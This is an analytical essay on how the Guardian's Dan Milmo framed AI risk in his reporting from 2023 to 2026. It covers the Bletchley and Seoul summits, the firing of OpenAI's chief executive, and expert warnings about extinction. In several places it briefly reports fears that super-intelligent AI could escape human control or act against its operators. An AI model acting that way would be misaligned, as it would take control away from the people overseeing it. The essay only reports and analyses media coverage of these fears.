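# AI risk in Dan Milmo's Guardian reporting, 2023 to 2026

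## Who Dan Milmo is, and how a news story frames a risk

Dan Milmo is the global technology editor of the Guardian, a British daily newspaper. Since 2023 he has reported on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI), the first AI safety summit, which the UK government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the dispute over whether AI could end humanity. People in that dispute also disagree about which dangers deserve attention. Existential risk is the risk that AI kills all humans or permanently takes away their control of the future. Near-term harms, such as biased decisions, disinformation, fraud and lost jobs, come from AI that is already in use or soon will be. Catastrophic risk is a broader term that covers extinction and other very large-scale harm, such as an engineered pandemic. A reporter with a few hundred words has to decide which of these to open with, whom to quote, and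 how much space to give to anyone who disagrees.

Milmo worked in business journalism before he covered AI risk. According to Live Forever Club's *Dan Milmo*, a directory profile last updated in July 2025, he joined the Guardian in 2000 and worked as transport correspondent, media business editor, deputy business and consumer editor and industrial editor. He took his present post in September 2021, fourteen months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

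Milmo covers a wide range of subjects. A media-database page, *Dan Milmo*, summarises 22 of his Guardian stories from June and July 2026. Alongside AI, they cover the jailing of two hackers who broke into Transport for London's systems, the UK's planned social media ban for under-16s, the competition regulator's plans for Apple's and Google's app stores, and the market value of SpaceX.

### What a frame is

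To frame a subject is to select some aspects of it and make them more salient, meaning more noticeable, meaningful or memorable. This definition comes from *Framing* (1993), by the communication scholar Robert Entman, who wrote that frames define a problem, diagnose its cause, make a moral judgement and suggest a remedy. His example was the cold war frame in American foreign news. Reporters treated certain civil wars as the problem, communist rebels as the cause, "atheistic aggression" as the judgement and US support for the other side as the remedy.

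An invented headline can include all four functions: "Reckless race between AI firms could end in catastrophe, say scientists urging licences". The problem is a catastrophe that has not happened yet. The cause is competition between companies, rather than the technology or the governments that permit it. "Reckless" is the judgement, and licences are the remedy. If a sub-editor cut "reckless", the headline would lose the judgement but keep the other three functions, which fits Entman's remark that a frame need not include all four.

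That headline is accurate if the scientists said those things, but it leaves out anyone whom a biased hiring program has already turned down. Entman held that omissions may matter as much as inclusions, because readers can hardly weigh another interpretation if they have little information about it.

Entman's evidence that wording matters includes an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. They asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. When they said the first programme would "save" 200 people, 72 per cent chose it over a gamble with the same average result. When they said 400 would die under the same programme, 22 per cent chose it. The effect is strong, but participants had only a short question to read. Entman warned that finding a frame in a text does not prove that it influenced readers, who bring their own beliefs.

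### Four questions to put to an article

Entman's functions turn into a usable method once they become questions about particular paragraphs. Four will do for Milmo's stories.

1. Who is the lead source, meaning the person or document whose claim supplies the headline and opening? The lead source usually gets to define the problem. Entman called the frame in a news text "the imprint of power", because it registers which people or interests competed to dominate the text.
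2. Who dissents, and how far down? A dissenting source is a person whom the reporter quotes as disagreeing with the lead source. Placement and repetition raise salience, so an objection in the third paragraph generally counts for more than the same objection in the fifteenth. Content matters as well. Entman distinguished scattering a few opposing facts through a story from challenging its dominant frame. A scientist who puts the odds of extinction at 1 per cent instead of 10 still accepts extinction as the problem; one who calls the whole question a distraction does not.
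3. Which near-term harms does the story name, and does it present them as part of the danger or as a rival to it? A reporter can list bias and fraud beside extinction as further reasons to worry, or can quote someone who thinks that talk of extinction draws attention away from them.
4. What remedy does the story offer? Before the 1991 Gulf war, Entman wrote, American news offered a choice between war now and sanctions now with war likely later. Negotiation between Iraq and Kuwait dropped out because no part of the political elite argued for it. Similarly, a story that weighs voluntary testing against licensing can look balanced and still leave out a ban, legal liability or no new rules at all.

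*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) traces the rivalry in the third question to March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the development of large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru and her co-authors replied through the DAIR Institute, a research organisation. They defined the problem differently and asked for attention to concrete short-term risks instead.

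Three scientists are especially relevant to the questions of which source leads a story and which source dissents. The press calls them the "godfathers of AI", and they shared the 2018 Turing award, computing's best-known prize, for work on neural networks. Geoffrey Hinton, a British-Canadian researcher at the University of Toronto, left Google in 2023 and has since warned that AI could escape human control. Yoshua Bengio, a professor at the University of Montreal, shares much of that worry and has argued for stronger regulation and more safety research. Yann LeCun, a French-American researcher who was Meta's chief AI scientist for years, rejects the claim that AI threatens humanity's existence. An article that opens with Hinton and brings in LeCun near the end therefore gives the warning more prominence than the dissent, even if it quotes both men fairly.

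### What this kind of reading cannot settle

Close reading of selected articles shows how Milmo built particular stories, but it would take a full count of his output to show how often he wrote about extinction compared with fraud or job losses. Stories picked for their bearing on AI risk will overstate its place in his work. They are also only part of the Guardian's coverage. The newspaper assigned AI to Hibaq Farah as well when it made her a UK technology reporter, according to Talking Biz News' *Farah becomes U.K. tech reporter at The Guardian*. Roush (2024), in *Guardian tech editor Hern is departing*, listed AI among the subjects covered by Alex Hern, a technology editor who was leaving the newspaper after 11 years.

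Some of the articles have joint bylines, and nobody outside the newsroom can tell who chose which quotation. Sub-editors, who check and trim copy before publication, usually write the headlines. This is a problem for a method that starts from the headline, because the opening paragraphs are better evidence of a reporter's own choices.

Reporters have little control over the events they cover. Governments decide when to hold a summit, companies decide when to release a model or disclose an accident, and campaigners time their letters to suit their aims. A frame that looks like Milmo's may have come from a press release. Entman wrote that journalists frequently let the most skilful media manipulators impose their frames on the news. What a reporter adds to such material, or puts beside it, is a useful guide to the reporter's own framing.

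### How the press as a whole covers AI risk

Studies of many outlets help distinguish Milmo's habits from those common across the press. The closest to his early AI coverage is *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund, 2024). It covers 5,846 articles that mention AI from 18 of the most visited English-language news sites without a subscription wall, including the Guardian. The articles run from 31 May 2022 to 31 May 2023, six months on either side of ChatGPT's launch.

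The researchers use "frame" more narrowly than Entman does, to mean a type of situation that a word calls up. For example, "warn" calls up a warning, with a speaker and a topic. They used software to label these frames in 49,120 sentences about AI and compared how often the frames appeared before and after the launch. They report a tenfold rise in coverage in their abstract, but their monthly averages rose from 132 articles before the launch to 842 after, a little over sixfold.

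Warning frames also roughly tripled as a share of all frames, and the proportion of articles with at least one danger-related frame rose from 37.7 to 44.8 per cent. Statement and leadership frames became more common too, which the researchers read as a sign that experts, executives and politicians had taken a larger part in the coverage.

Two annotators then read 400 sentences that contained danger-related frames, half from each period. One judged AI to be the source of the danger in 35 per cent of the earlier sentences and 64 per cent of the later ones; the other's figures were 31 and 67.5. Much of the increase came from sentences about specific abuses such as AI-assisted fraud. The share about very broad or unspecified threats, such as unexplained "AI risks", also about doubled, from 13 to 28 per cent by one annotator's count and from 16 to 30.5 by the other's. These percentages apply only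 to sentences already about danger, not to AI news as a whole, and the sample ends five months before the Bletchley Park summit.

Ryazanov and colleagues also summarise earlier work that gives a reason to study individual reporters. Nguyen and Hekman found that a few "AI alpha journalists" wrote a disproportionate share of the coverage. Cade Metz alone wrote more than 200 of 3,098 articles in four US and UK outlets over 11 years. Brennen and colleagues found a similar concentration among sources in US and UK media, where the ten most cited AI scholars took up 70 per cent of the space given to such experts.

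The best comparison for the mix of risks is *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025). They used the language model GPT-4o to find and summarise the negative effects of AI in articles published between January 2022 and October 2024, and then sort the summaries into seven categories from a catalogue of AI risks kept at MIT. The results cover 12,385 articles from 105 news sites in six countries. The figures below are percentages of each country's articles, and one article can count in several rows.

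| Risk category | UK | US | Australia | India | Israel | South Africa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 38.0 | 31.1 | 38.7 | 34.6 | 35.0 | 32.5 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental | 36.8 | 37.4 | 34.6 | 28.9 | 25.2 | 44.7 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 21.2 | 20.2 | 20.5 | 15.5 | 25.9 | 24.3 |
| System safety, failures and limitations | 18.9 | 20.1 | 14.4 | 14.8 | 21.4 | 18.4 |
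| Misinformation | 18.4 | 19.5 | 21.9 | 16.4 | 15.4 | 18.9 |
| Privacy and security | 15.4 | 14.4 | 16.6 | 15.9 | 18.8 | 15.0 |
| Human-computer interaction | 10.9 | 9.2 | 9.3 | 8.2 | 6.4 | 8.3 |

British outlets wrote most about people misusing AI, followed closely by economic and environmental harm. The Guardian published 803 of the 2,114 UK articles, or 38 per cent, so the UK figures partly reflect Milmo's own paper and are a poor independent benchmark for his reporting. The categories also don't separate near-term from catastrophic risk. "Malicious actors" includes both email scams and biological weapons, and "system safety" includes both AI that pursues its own goals and AI that makes mistakes.

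Allaham and colleagues compared outlets by political leaning only within the United States, so their comparison excludes the Guardian. Right-leaning American outlets gave more of their coverage to misuse than left-leaning ones did (43.1 per cent against 36.2) and less to socioeconomic and environmental harm (25.7 against 36.7). On system safety, right-leaning outlets focused on extinction and loss of control, meaning AI that acts against its operators' wishes in ways they cannot stop, while left-leaning outlets focused on unreliable products. It is unclear whether British papers divide in the same way. In 2018 Brennen found that left-leaning UK outlets stressed discrimination, algorithmic bias and privacy, while right-leaning ones stressed economics and geopolitics, but Roe and Perkins found no strong polarisation in UK headlines from early 2023.

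The same three researchers measured existential risk separately in a larger sample from the same period. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers 16,312 articles from 157 news sites in 27 countries, each reporting at least one negative effect of AI. Existential risks appeared in 7.24 per cent of the articles, societal risks such as job losses and political manipulation in 50.6 per cent, and legal and rights-related risks such as privacy and discrimination in 32.9 per cent. Existential risks appeared in 9.0 per cent of articles from Europe, which includes the UK, and 6.7 per cent of those from North America. Right-leaning outlets again mentioned them more often than left-leaning ones (9.1 per cent compared with 6.8). The paper gives article counts by country but doesn't list the outlets, so the Guardian's inclusion is likely but unconfirmed.

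The 7.24 per cent is probably a little high. In a test against human coders, GPT-4o caught 95 per cent of the existential risks, but a quarter of the items it put in that category did not belong there. The printed instructions to the model also define existential threats, apparently by a copying error, as unequal access to AI. Even so, the figure is useful as a rough estimate. About one in fourteen of the articles that mentioned any harm from AI raised human extinction or the collapse of civilisation.

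The Swedish study by Bruinsma and colleagues covers 74 opinion pieces from leading Swedish newspapers, so it includes no news reports and no Guardian articles. Three academics coded the pieces as stressing no risk, short-term risk or long-term risk. Emphasis on short-term risk grew from 2022 onwards. Academics wrote 31 of the pieces and politicians wrote 14. Coders had to choose one label for each piece, so the scheme doesn't properly fit an article that treats bias and extinction as parts of a single danger, or one that reports a quarrel between people worried about bias and people worried about extinction.

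## 2023: extinction warnings and the Bletchley Park summit

Milmo's stories from the autumn of 2023 draw on two short public texts from earlier in the year. The first is the Future of Life Institute's pause letter of March. Its signatories wanted a six-month halt to work on any system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. They described an "out-of-control race to develop and deploy ever more powerful digital minds" (quoted in Fortune, 2023) and urged governments to impose a moratorium if the companies would not agree to one. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, but the companies did not pause.

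In May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published the second text, a single sentence signed by hundreds of executives and academics, including Hinton and Bengio. The signatories called for the risk of extinction from AI to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They named a problem, in Entman's sense, but no cause or remedy, which made the sentence easy to sign and quote.

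The British government then called a summit on "frontier AI", its term for the most capable models. It chose to focus on the dangers of misuse (for example, help with biological weapons) and loss of control. Reporters covering the summit therefore started from an agenda that favoured catastrophic risk.

Milmo had written about AI risk before September, including two stories that began with companies talking about their own technology. In April he reported a warning from Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, that AI could do harm if companies deployed it wrongly. In July he covered the Frontier Model Forum, a safety body that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic set up for themselves.

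### Four autumn stories

Milmo's framing varied considerably across four stories published within six weeks. On 21 September The Guardian (2023) published his interview with Max Tegmark, the physicist who organised the pause letter. *AI firms must be held responsible for harm they cause*, published on 24 October, covered policy proposals from 23 experts. Milmo (2023) reported an interview with Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, in *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*, which ran in the newspaper on 25 October. *AI doomsday warnings a distraction from the danger it already poses*, published on 29 October, led with Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the AI company Cohere.

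| Story | Lead source | Disagreement | Near-term harms | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tegmark interview | Tegmark | Nobody disputes the danger | Deepfakes, disinformation | A pause until models meet safety standards; limits on open-source models |
| Liability proposals | The 23 experts, with Stuart Russell as spokesman | LeCun, briefly and late | Social injustice, damage to professions | Legal liability, licences, outside audits, more spending on safety |
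| Hassabis interview | Hassabis | Hassabis qualifies his own comparisons | Hassabis calls present systems safe | A scientific panel first, inspections eventually |
| Gomez interview | Gomez | The government, Hinton and Bengio | Misinformation | Ways for the public to recognise AI-made media |

Tegmark blamed competition rather than the executives he was warning about. He told Milmo that many of them privately wanted a pause but were trapped by the race, because "no company can pause alone". On that account only governments can stop the race, and Tegmark praised the coming summit and asked for urgent intervention. He also wanted governments to act on open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt. In support, Milmo cited an unnamed British expert who had warned Meta, which had just released its Llama 2 model, that doing so was like handing out a template for a nuclear bomb. No one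 in the story speaks for Meta or makes the usual case for open models, that outsiders can inspect them and small companies can afford them.

Milmo covered the near-term harms in one sentence of his own, writing that fears range from immediate ones, such as deepfake videos and mass-produced disinformation, to super-intelligent AI that escapes human control. Because this puts both kinds of risk on a single scale, a reader could conclude that everyone worried about AI fears the same thing and differs only on how soon it will happen. Tegmark brought the two even closer in time by objecting to calling "god-like" AI a long-term threat, since some people in the field expected it within a few years.

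Hassabis also said the world had taken too long to respond to climate change and must not delay as long with AI. He proposed three stages of international oversight, none of which would stop Google DeepMind from training its next model. According to the long extract in Slashdot's *AI Risk Must Be Treated As Seriously As Climate Crisis*, the first stage was a body like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which scientists agree on the evidence and publish reports. Next would come an international safety laboratory modelled on Cern, the particle physics centre, and perhaps one day an equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites.

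Milmo gave Hassabis's qualifications reasonable space. Hassabis said that no existing institution was a direct fit for AI and that god-like systems were a long way off. He also said current systems "aren't of risk", though the next few generations might be. His claim about current systems is hard to reconcile with his statement to Milmo that AI's risks fall into three "equally important" categories, one of which is the harm AI already does. The extract opens with bioweapons and super-intelligence, so a reader who stopped early would not have learned that he ranked present harms equally.

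The comparison with climate change was meant to convey urgency, but it reminded some readers of an industry protecting itself. On Slashdot, a discussion site for technologists, a highly rated comment pointed out that the people most responsible for the climate crisis had ignored it and campaigned against action. Another commenter replied that the big companies wanted rules that would hold back smaller rivals. These are a handful of anonymous comments, but they fit Entman's caution that readers bring their own beliefs to a frame.

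### Where the dissenters appear

The liability story is the clearest example of dissent appearing late and briefly. It opens with the experts' warning that powerful AI threatens social stability. Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, calls it "utterly reckless" to make systems more capable before anyone knows how to make them safe. Milmo waits until after the proposals to report that some experts think the existential fears are overblown, and that LeCun had called the idea of AI exterminating humans "preposterous". The next paragraph begins with "Nonetheless" and returns to the experts' case.

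The word "nonetheless" shows readers which side the liability story is about. The story quotes LeCun's verdict but leaves out his arguments, so readers cannot weigh them, while his opponents get a list of policies and the last word. In the Financial Times interview that the quotation came from, LeCun said that AI needed several conceptual breakthroughs before it could match human intelligence, and that being intelligent does not create a desire to dominate. He also accused companies of using safety fears to win regulation that would shut out competitors.

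Milmo quoted LeCun's word "preposterous" in several pieces that autumn, always at second hand, whereas he interviewed Tegmark and Hassabis himself. The difference may have practical explanations. LeCun had spoken to the Financial Times only days before the liability story, Hassabis was based in London, and there is no evidence of whether Milmo asked LeCun for an interview. Either way, readers got only one adjective from the best-known sceptic, while the people giving warnings could explain their views.

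The Gomez story departs from the pattern by placing the warning lower in the article. Gomez helped write the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind modern chatbots, so he had as much technical authority as most of those warning of catastrophe. He told Milmo that researchers should study existential risk but that it was an unproductive subject for public policy because it distracted politicians from more immediate dangers. His main example was misinformation. Milmo then cites a government paper that could not rule out an existential threat, followed by the fears of Hinton and Bengio, and finally LeCun's view with some of his reasons.

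The side that leads a story gets most of the space, and the other side appears lower down as context. This is ordinary news writing, and a reporter can follow it without favouring extinction warnings. The choice of leads tilts the coverage, since three of the four stories in the table open with a warning about advanced AI and one opens with a critic of such warnings.

Milmo's September article *Experts disagree over threat posed* gave proper space to DAIR, Timnit Gebru's institute, and to William Dally, chief scientist of the chipmaker Nvidia. Neither accepts extinction as the problem, but their objections are quite different. Gebru and her co-authors had replied to the pause letter in March by pointing to worker exploitation, data taken without consent, synthetic media that reproduces prejudice, and the concentration of power in a few companies. They wanted regulation soon. Dally told a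 US Senate hearing in September that uncontrollable general AI was science fiction, and that people would always decide how much power to give their machines. His employer sells the chips that AI companies need, so he had a commercial reason to calm legislators.

Gebru's side of the argument is much harder to find in the other stories. The 23 experts mentioned social injustice, and Hassabis put present harms in one of his three categories, but their main concern was more advanced AI. The Tegmark, liability and Gomez stories quote no specialist in algorithmic bias. Gomez, the critic most sympathetic to present-day concerns, ran an AI company and talked mainly about misinformation.

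Every side treated misinformation as a risk. Tegmark's story listed it as an immediate fear, Gomez thought it urgent, and the government included it in its risk papers. The coverage of job losses cited an estimate by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, that 27 per cent of jobs were in occupations at high risk of automation. A reporter can write about either subject without identifying anyone whom AI has already harmed. A story about bias usually has to identify such people, because the evidence consists of particular cases in which a system wrongly refused someone a loan or matched them to a suspect's face.

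Other outlets also mixed extinction risk with present harms. When Pichai responded to the pause letter in March, Fortune reported his view that AI might conceivably destroy humanity and, in one sentence, noted that phone scammers were already cloning the voices of people's relatives to ask for money.

### Bletchley Park

Rishi Sunak, the prime minister, quoted the extinction statement in a speech on 26 October. He said that humanity might in the most extreme case lose control of AI completely, and added that nobody should lose sleep over this yet. He also said Britain would not rush to regulate. Milmo reported Sunak's comparison with nuclear war, which came from the statement AI executives had signed five months earlier. A reader who saw the comparison in May, September and October might reasonably take it for three separate judgements.

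About 100 politicians, executives and researchers attended the summit on 1 and 2 November, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. Joe Biden, Xi Jinping, Emmanuel Macron and Olaf Scholz did not attend, though China sent a delegation. On the first day, 28 countries and the EU signed the Bletchley declaration, recognising that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also listed bias, privacy and fairness among the issues governments should address.

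The Guardian's report, by Kiran Stacey and Milmo, carried the headline *UK, US, EU and China sign declaration of AI's 'catastrophic' danger*. "Catastrophic" was an accurate choice of word from a long diplomatic text. The warning was also the newest part of the document, since governments had been promising to deal with bias for years but had never signed a joint warning of this kind with China. But the headline leaves readers thinking that the governments agreed on more than they did.

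*Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, an account of the meeting from Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, describes a "very polite but fundamental disagreement" about what the problem was. In the weeks beforehand, Stuart Russell had made the case that AI poses an existential risk most powerfully, in speeches and in the press. Milmo's liability story, with Russell as its spokesman, was part of that publicity. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute was among the experts who did not share Russell's view.

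In the following week's technology newsletter, Milmo asked whether the summit had been a "vanity jamboree". None of the four news stories had covered the possibility that it mattered mainly as publicity for its host.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Gomez's complaint was already familiar by October. In June the editors of *Nature* had told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI posed risks today. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay written in reply, quotes their conclusion that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". Other critics add that AI companies have a motive to encourage talk of all-powerful AI, because it flatters them and keeps regulators busy with products that do not exist.

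*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out in steps the argument that talk of existential risk is a distraction. The first premise is that such talk has effects such as more hype and investment and more prominence for technology executives. The second is that these effects draw effort away from present harms. For each effect, a critic has to show that it exists, that talk of extinction caused it, and that it takes something away from work on present harms.

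The middle step is often the weakest. Investment in AI did soar in 2023, but *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* gives a simpler explanation, which is that ChatGPT attracted the money and the rush to build then made more people worry about extinction. The argument about executives holds up better. Companies that resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves could well delay action on present harms, although executives might have had the same access to ministers if nobody had mentioned extinction.

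The political scientists Hoes and Gilardi tested the claim in three experiments between February and June 2024, reported in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They recruited 10,800 people, 1,500 in the UK and the rest in the US, through Prolific, an online platform for research participants. One group read five headlines and opening passages about existential threats, a second read about immediate harms and a third about benefits, while a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years and how serious they would be.

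As expected, the existential headlines raised readers' ratings of AI's capacity to cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and by 0.25 in the third. If the distraction argument were right about readers, their ratings of immediate harms should have fallen. The table shows how those ratings changed among people who read the existential headlines, with p-values corrected for the large number of tests. Researchers conventionally treat a value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

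| Rating of immediate harms | First measured | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capacity to cause them (1 to 5) | +0.18 in Study 1 (p below 0.01) | +0.12 (p = 0.22) |
| Likelihood within ten years (1 to 10) | +0.36 in Study 2 (p = 0.37) | +0.07 (p = 0.71) |
| Seriousness if they occur (1 to 10) | −0.42 in Study 2 (p = 0.051) | +0.11 (p = 0.67) |

Only the fall of 0.42 suggests distraction, and it just missed significance and disappeared in the larger third study. Participants in that study also rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read. The published figures don't show whether British readers reacted differently from Americans, a gap that matters for a British newspaper. The UK participants were all in Study 2, where the fall appeared, and Hoes and Gilardi ran the third study only in the US.

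This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people dismiss bias or fraud. It is weaker evidence about the effect of months of such coverage, and weaker still about the version of the argument that Gomez made to Milmo, which concerned politicians. Readers can worry more about extinction without worrying less about anything else, but ministers have limited time and newspapers have limited space. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that the experiments weigh against distraction in individual readers but leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It also cites work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas can obscure documented harms.

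The Bletchley Park summit offers a modest test of that institutional claim. The UK Government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) summarises the first day's roundtables, four of which dealt with risks. Three covered the misuse of frontier AI, unpredictable leaps in capability, and loss of control. The fourth covered the effects on society, combining elections, bias, crime and inequality in one session.

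## Late 2023 to 2024: company disputes, elections and Hinton's odds

On 17 November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley Park summit, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with its members. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Altman returned within days. The board gave few details, but Reuters reported one possible reason, that several researchers had written to the board before the dismissal about a discovery they thought could threaten humanity. The discovery involved a model called Q* (pronounced "Q star"), which could solve school-level maths problems.

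Milmo's story of 23 November had the headline *OpenAI 'was working on advanced model so powerful it alarmed staff'*. Euronews' *OpenAI was working on new AI model that could threaten humanity* (2023), based on the same Reuters report, presented the model itself as dangerous. The Guardian's wording is more careful, since staff could have been alarmed without good reason. But both outlets place the staff's warning just before Sam Altman's sacking, which encourages readers to think the warning led to it.

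That connection now looks weak. The Verge soon quoted a source who said the board had never received such a letter. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of an outside law firm's review, which found that concerns about product safety had not led to the dismissal. OpenAI wrote the summary itself and kept the full review private, so the summary isn't conclusive. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman, also said later that he had withheld information from the board. The dispute seems to have been mainly about trust, although for a few days it was reported as a story about a threat to humanity.

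The warning in Milmo's story came from OpenAI's own researchers rather than the professors and chief executives who led his autumn coverage. But the researchers were anonymous and Reuters had not seen their letter, so readers could not check what they knew or whether they had a grievance.

### Jobs, scams and elections

In January 2024 Milmo wrote two stories, nine days apart, each about a near-term harm from AI. The first, on 15 January, led with Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF). She said that AI would affect 40 per cent of jobs and probably worsen inequality, and that countries needed social safety nets for vulnerable workers.

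*AI Will Affect 40% of Jobs, Probably Worsen Inequality*, a Democratic Underground forum post that reproduces much of the story, includes the IMF's estimate that about 60 per cent of jobs in advanced economies are exposed to AI, compared with 40 per cent in emerging economies and 26 per cent in low-income countries. The IMF expected AI to harm about half of the exposed jobs in advanced economies, or roughly 30 per cent of all jobs there, and to make some other workers more productive. It thought surgeons, lawyers and judges were fairly safe, because AI would assist them rather than replace them, and that telemarketers were much less safe. Dishwashers and performers had little exposure to AI.

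Georgieva wanted governments to protect workers, whereas Tegmark and the 23 experts in the extinction stories had wanted governments to restrain AI companies. The IMF itself supplied the main qualification, that AI would also help some workers, so Milmo did not have to present the story as a quarrel between people with different fears.

The second story, on 24 January, led with a warning from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the British spy agency GCHQ. *AI to make scam emails look genuine, UK cybersecurity agency warns*, as republished by the Azerbaijani newspaper Xalq Qazeti, gives the agency's reasoning, which is that chatbots can write convincing messages without the spelling and grammar mistakes that used to give scammers away. The NCSC expected that by 2025 everyone would struggle to recognise such messages, however much they knew about security. If that was right,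 training people to be more careful could help only to a limited extent.

The agency also expected more ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's computers and demand payment. It said AI would help attackers find and sort targets and would make attacks easier for amateurs, but would not make the ransomware code itself more effective. Milmo mentioned recent attacks on the British Library and Royal Mail, though he did not report that the attackers had used AI.

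Neither story opens by comparing its subject with extinction. In the autumn interviews, by contrast, Milmo mentioned deepfakes and disinformation mostly as items on a longer list of fears. He had already treated disinformation as a subject of its own in May 2023, when he and Alex Hern wrote about experts' fears that AI-made disinformation would disrupt the British and American elections due in 2024.

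In January 2024 some voters in New Hampshire received phone calls that imitated Joe Biden's voice and told them not to vote in the state's primary. But in December Meta reported that AI-made content about elections, politics and social issues was less than 1 per cent of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated during the year's major elections. Meta has an interest in a low figure, and fact-checkers see only part of what circulates. Still, the worst predictions about AI and the elections had not come true on its platforms. Readers can check a forecast about an election, or the NCSC's forecast about scams, within a year or two, but they cannot check a 30-year forecast of extinction that soon.

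Bias had no equivalent story in January. One likely reason is that the IMF and the NCSC are large institutions that publish reports on dates they choose, in the IMF's case on the eve of the World Economic Forum in Davos, while people rejected by hiring programs have no press office to publicize their cases. Giving near-term harms their own stories therefore drew more attention to some harms than to others.

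Between the two January stories, Milmo reported the reaction to a promise by Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most intellectual tasks at or above human level. Zuckerberg had also said Meta might make it open source. Futurism repeated comments to the Guardian by Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at the University of Southampton and an adviser to the United Nations on AI. She called Meta's suggestion "so irresponsible" and said it was "really very scary" to think of such a system being released before anyone had worked out how to regulate it. She also thought AGI was probably many years away.

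Hall objected partly to the timing and wanted regulation to come first, which was close to what Tegmark had said about open models in September. This time, however, Milmo was reporting on a plan that a named executive had announced, so readers learned what the company wanted to do as well as why that worried people.

### Seoul and the departures from OpenAI

The second AI safety summit took place in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024. Milmo's story the day before, *World is ill-prepared for breakthroughs in AI, say experts*, led with a paper in *Science* by 25 scientists and policy specialists, including Hinton and Bengio. They complained that governments had done too little in the six months since Bletchley and that the industry was treating safety and ethics "as an afterthought". The University of Oxford's press release about the paper, *World leaders still need to wake up to AI risks*, repeated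 the complaint.

The *Science* paper was a revised version of the one Milmo had covered in his October 2023 story on liability. The experts released the first version a week before the Bletchley summit and the second a day before the Seoul summit. Milmo was right to report both, since publication in a leading journal is news and the recommendations had changed. But the two stories are weaker evidence of growing alarm among scientists than they appear, because largely the same people were making much the same case in both papers.

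At the summit, 16 companies, including some from China and the Middle East, signed the "Frontier AI Safety Commitments". Sunak called this a world first and said in the UK government's announcement that the companies would provide "transparency and accountability" on their plans. Developers that had not yet published frameworks explaining how they measured the risks of their most capable models would do so. According to the UK government's closing statement, governments would work on further proposals before the next summit, in France.

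The *Science* paper called for rules that would tighten automatically as AI reached certain levels of ability, but the companies agreed to write their own standards. The official announcement described a success, while Milmo's story led readers to expect a failure. Both accounts had some basis, since the commitments gave outsiders something to hold companies to but were voluntary.

OpenAI was one of the 16. About a week before it signed, Jan Leike resigned as co-head of its "superalignment" team, which worked on how to control AI much more intelligent than people. Ilya Sutskever, the team's other head and the company's chief scientist, left the same week. On 17 May, Leike publicly accused OpenAI of putting products ahead of safety. *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized 'shiny products' over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) reported his complaint.

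In August, Fortune (2024) named eight more people who had left OpenAI, including the co-founder John Schulman. Its lead source, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, said the resignations had decimated the company's AGI safety staff. Six months after the anonymous warnings about Q*, OpenAI's critics had begun to speak under their own names.

Departing employees know things that professors do not, such as whether a safety team received the computing power its managers had promised. They may also have quarrelled with their employer. OpenAI had asked leavers to sign agreements not to criticise it. Kokotajlo refused, at the risk of losing valuable shares, which makes him a more credible witness to what happened inside the company, but it does not make him or Leike a better judge of whether AI will end humanity. Fast Company Middle East reported that Leike had once put the probability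 of that between 10 and 90 per cent.

### How Hinton "shortened" the odds

Hinton had also left his employer, resigning from Google in 2023 to speak more freely about AI. In December 2024, by then a Nobel laureate in physics, he gave an interview to BBC Radio 4's *Today* programme, whose guest editor was the former chancellor Sajid Javid. The headline of Milmo's 27 December story about the interview said that the "godfather of AI" had shortened the odds of the technology wiping out humanity over the next 30 years.

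Bookmakers shorten the odds on a result when they start to think it is more likely, so readers would have understood from the phrase that Hinton had changed his mind. Milmo also used it in his opening sentence, so it was not only a sub-editor's choice.

Milmo quoted the exchange later in the article. Asked on the programme whether he had changed his estimate of a one in ten chance, Hinton answered, "Not really, 10% to 20%." Javid said, "you're going up". "If anything," Hinton replied, adding that people had never had to deal with things more intelligent than themselves.

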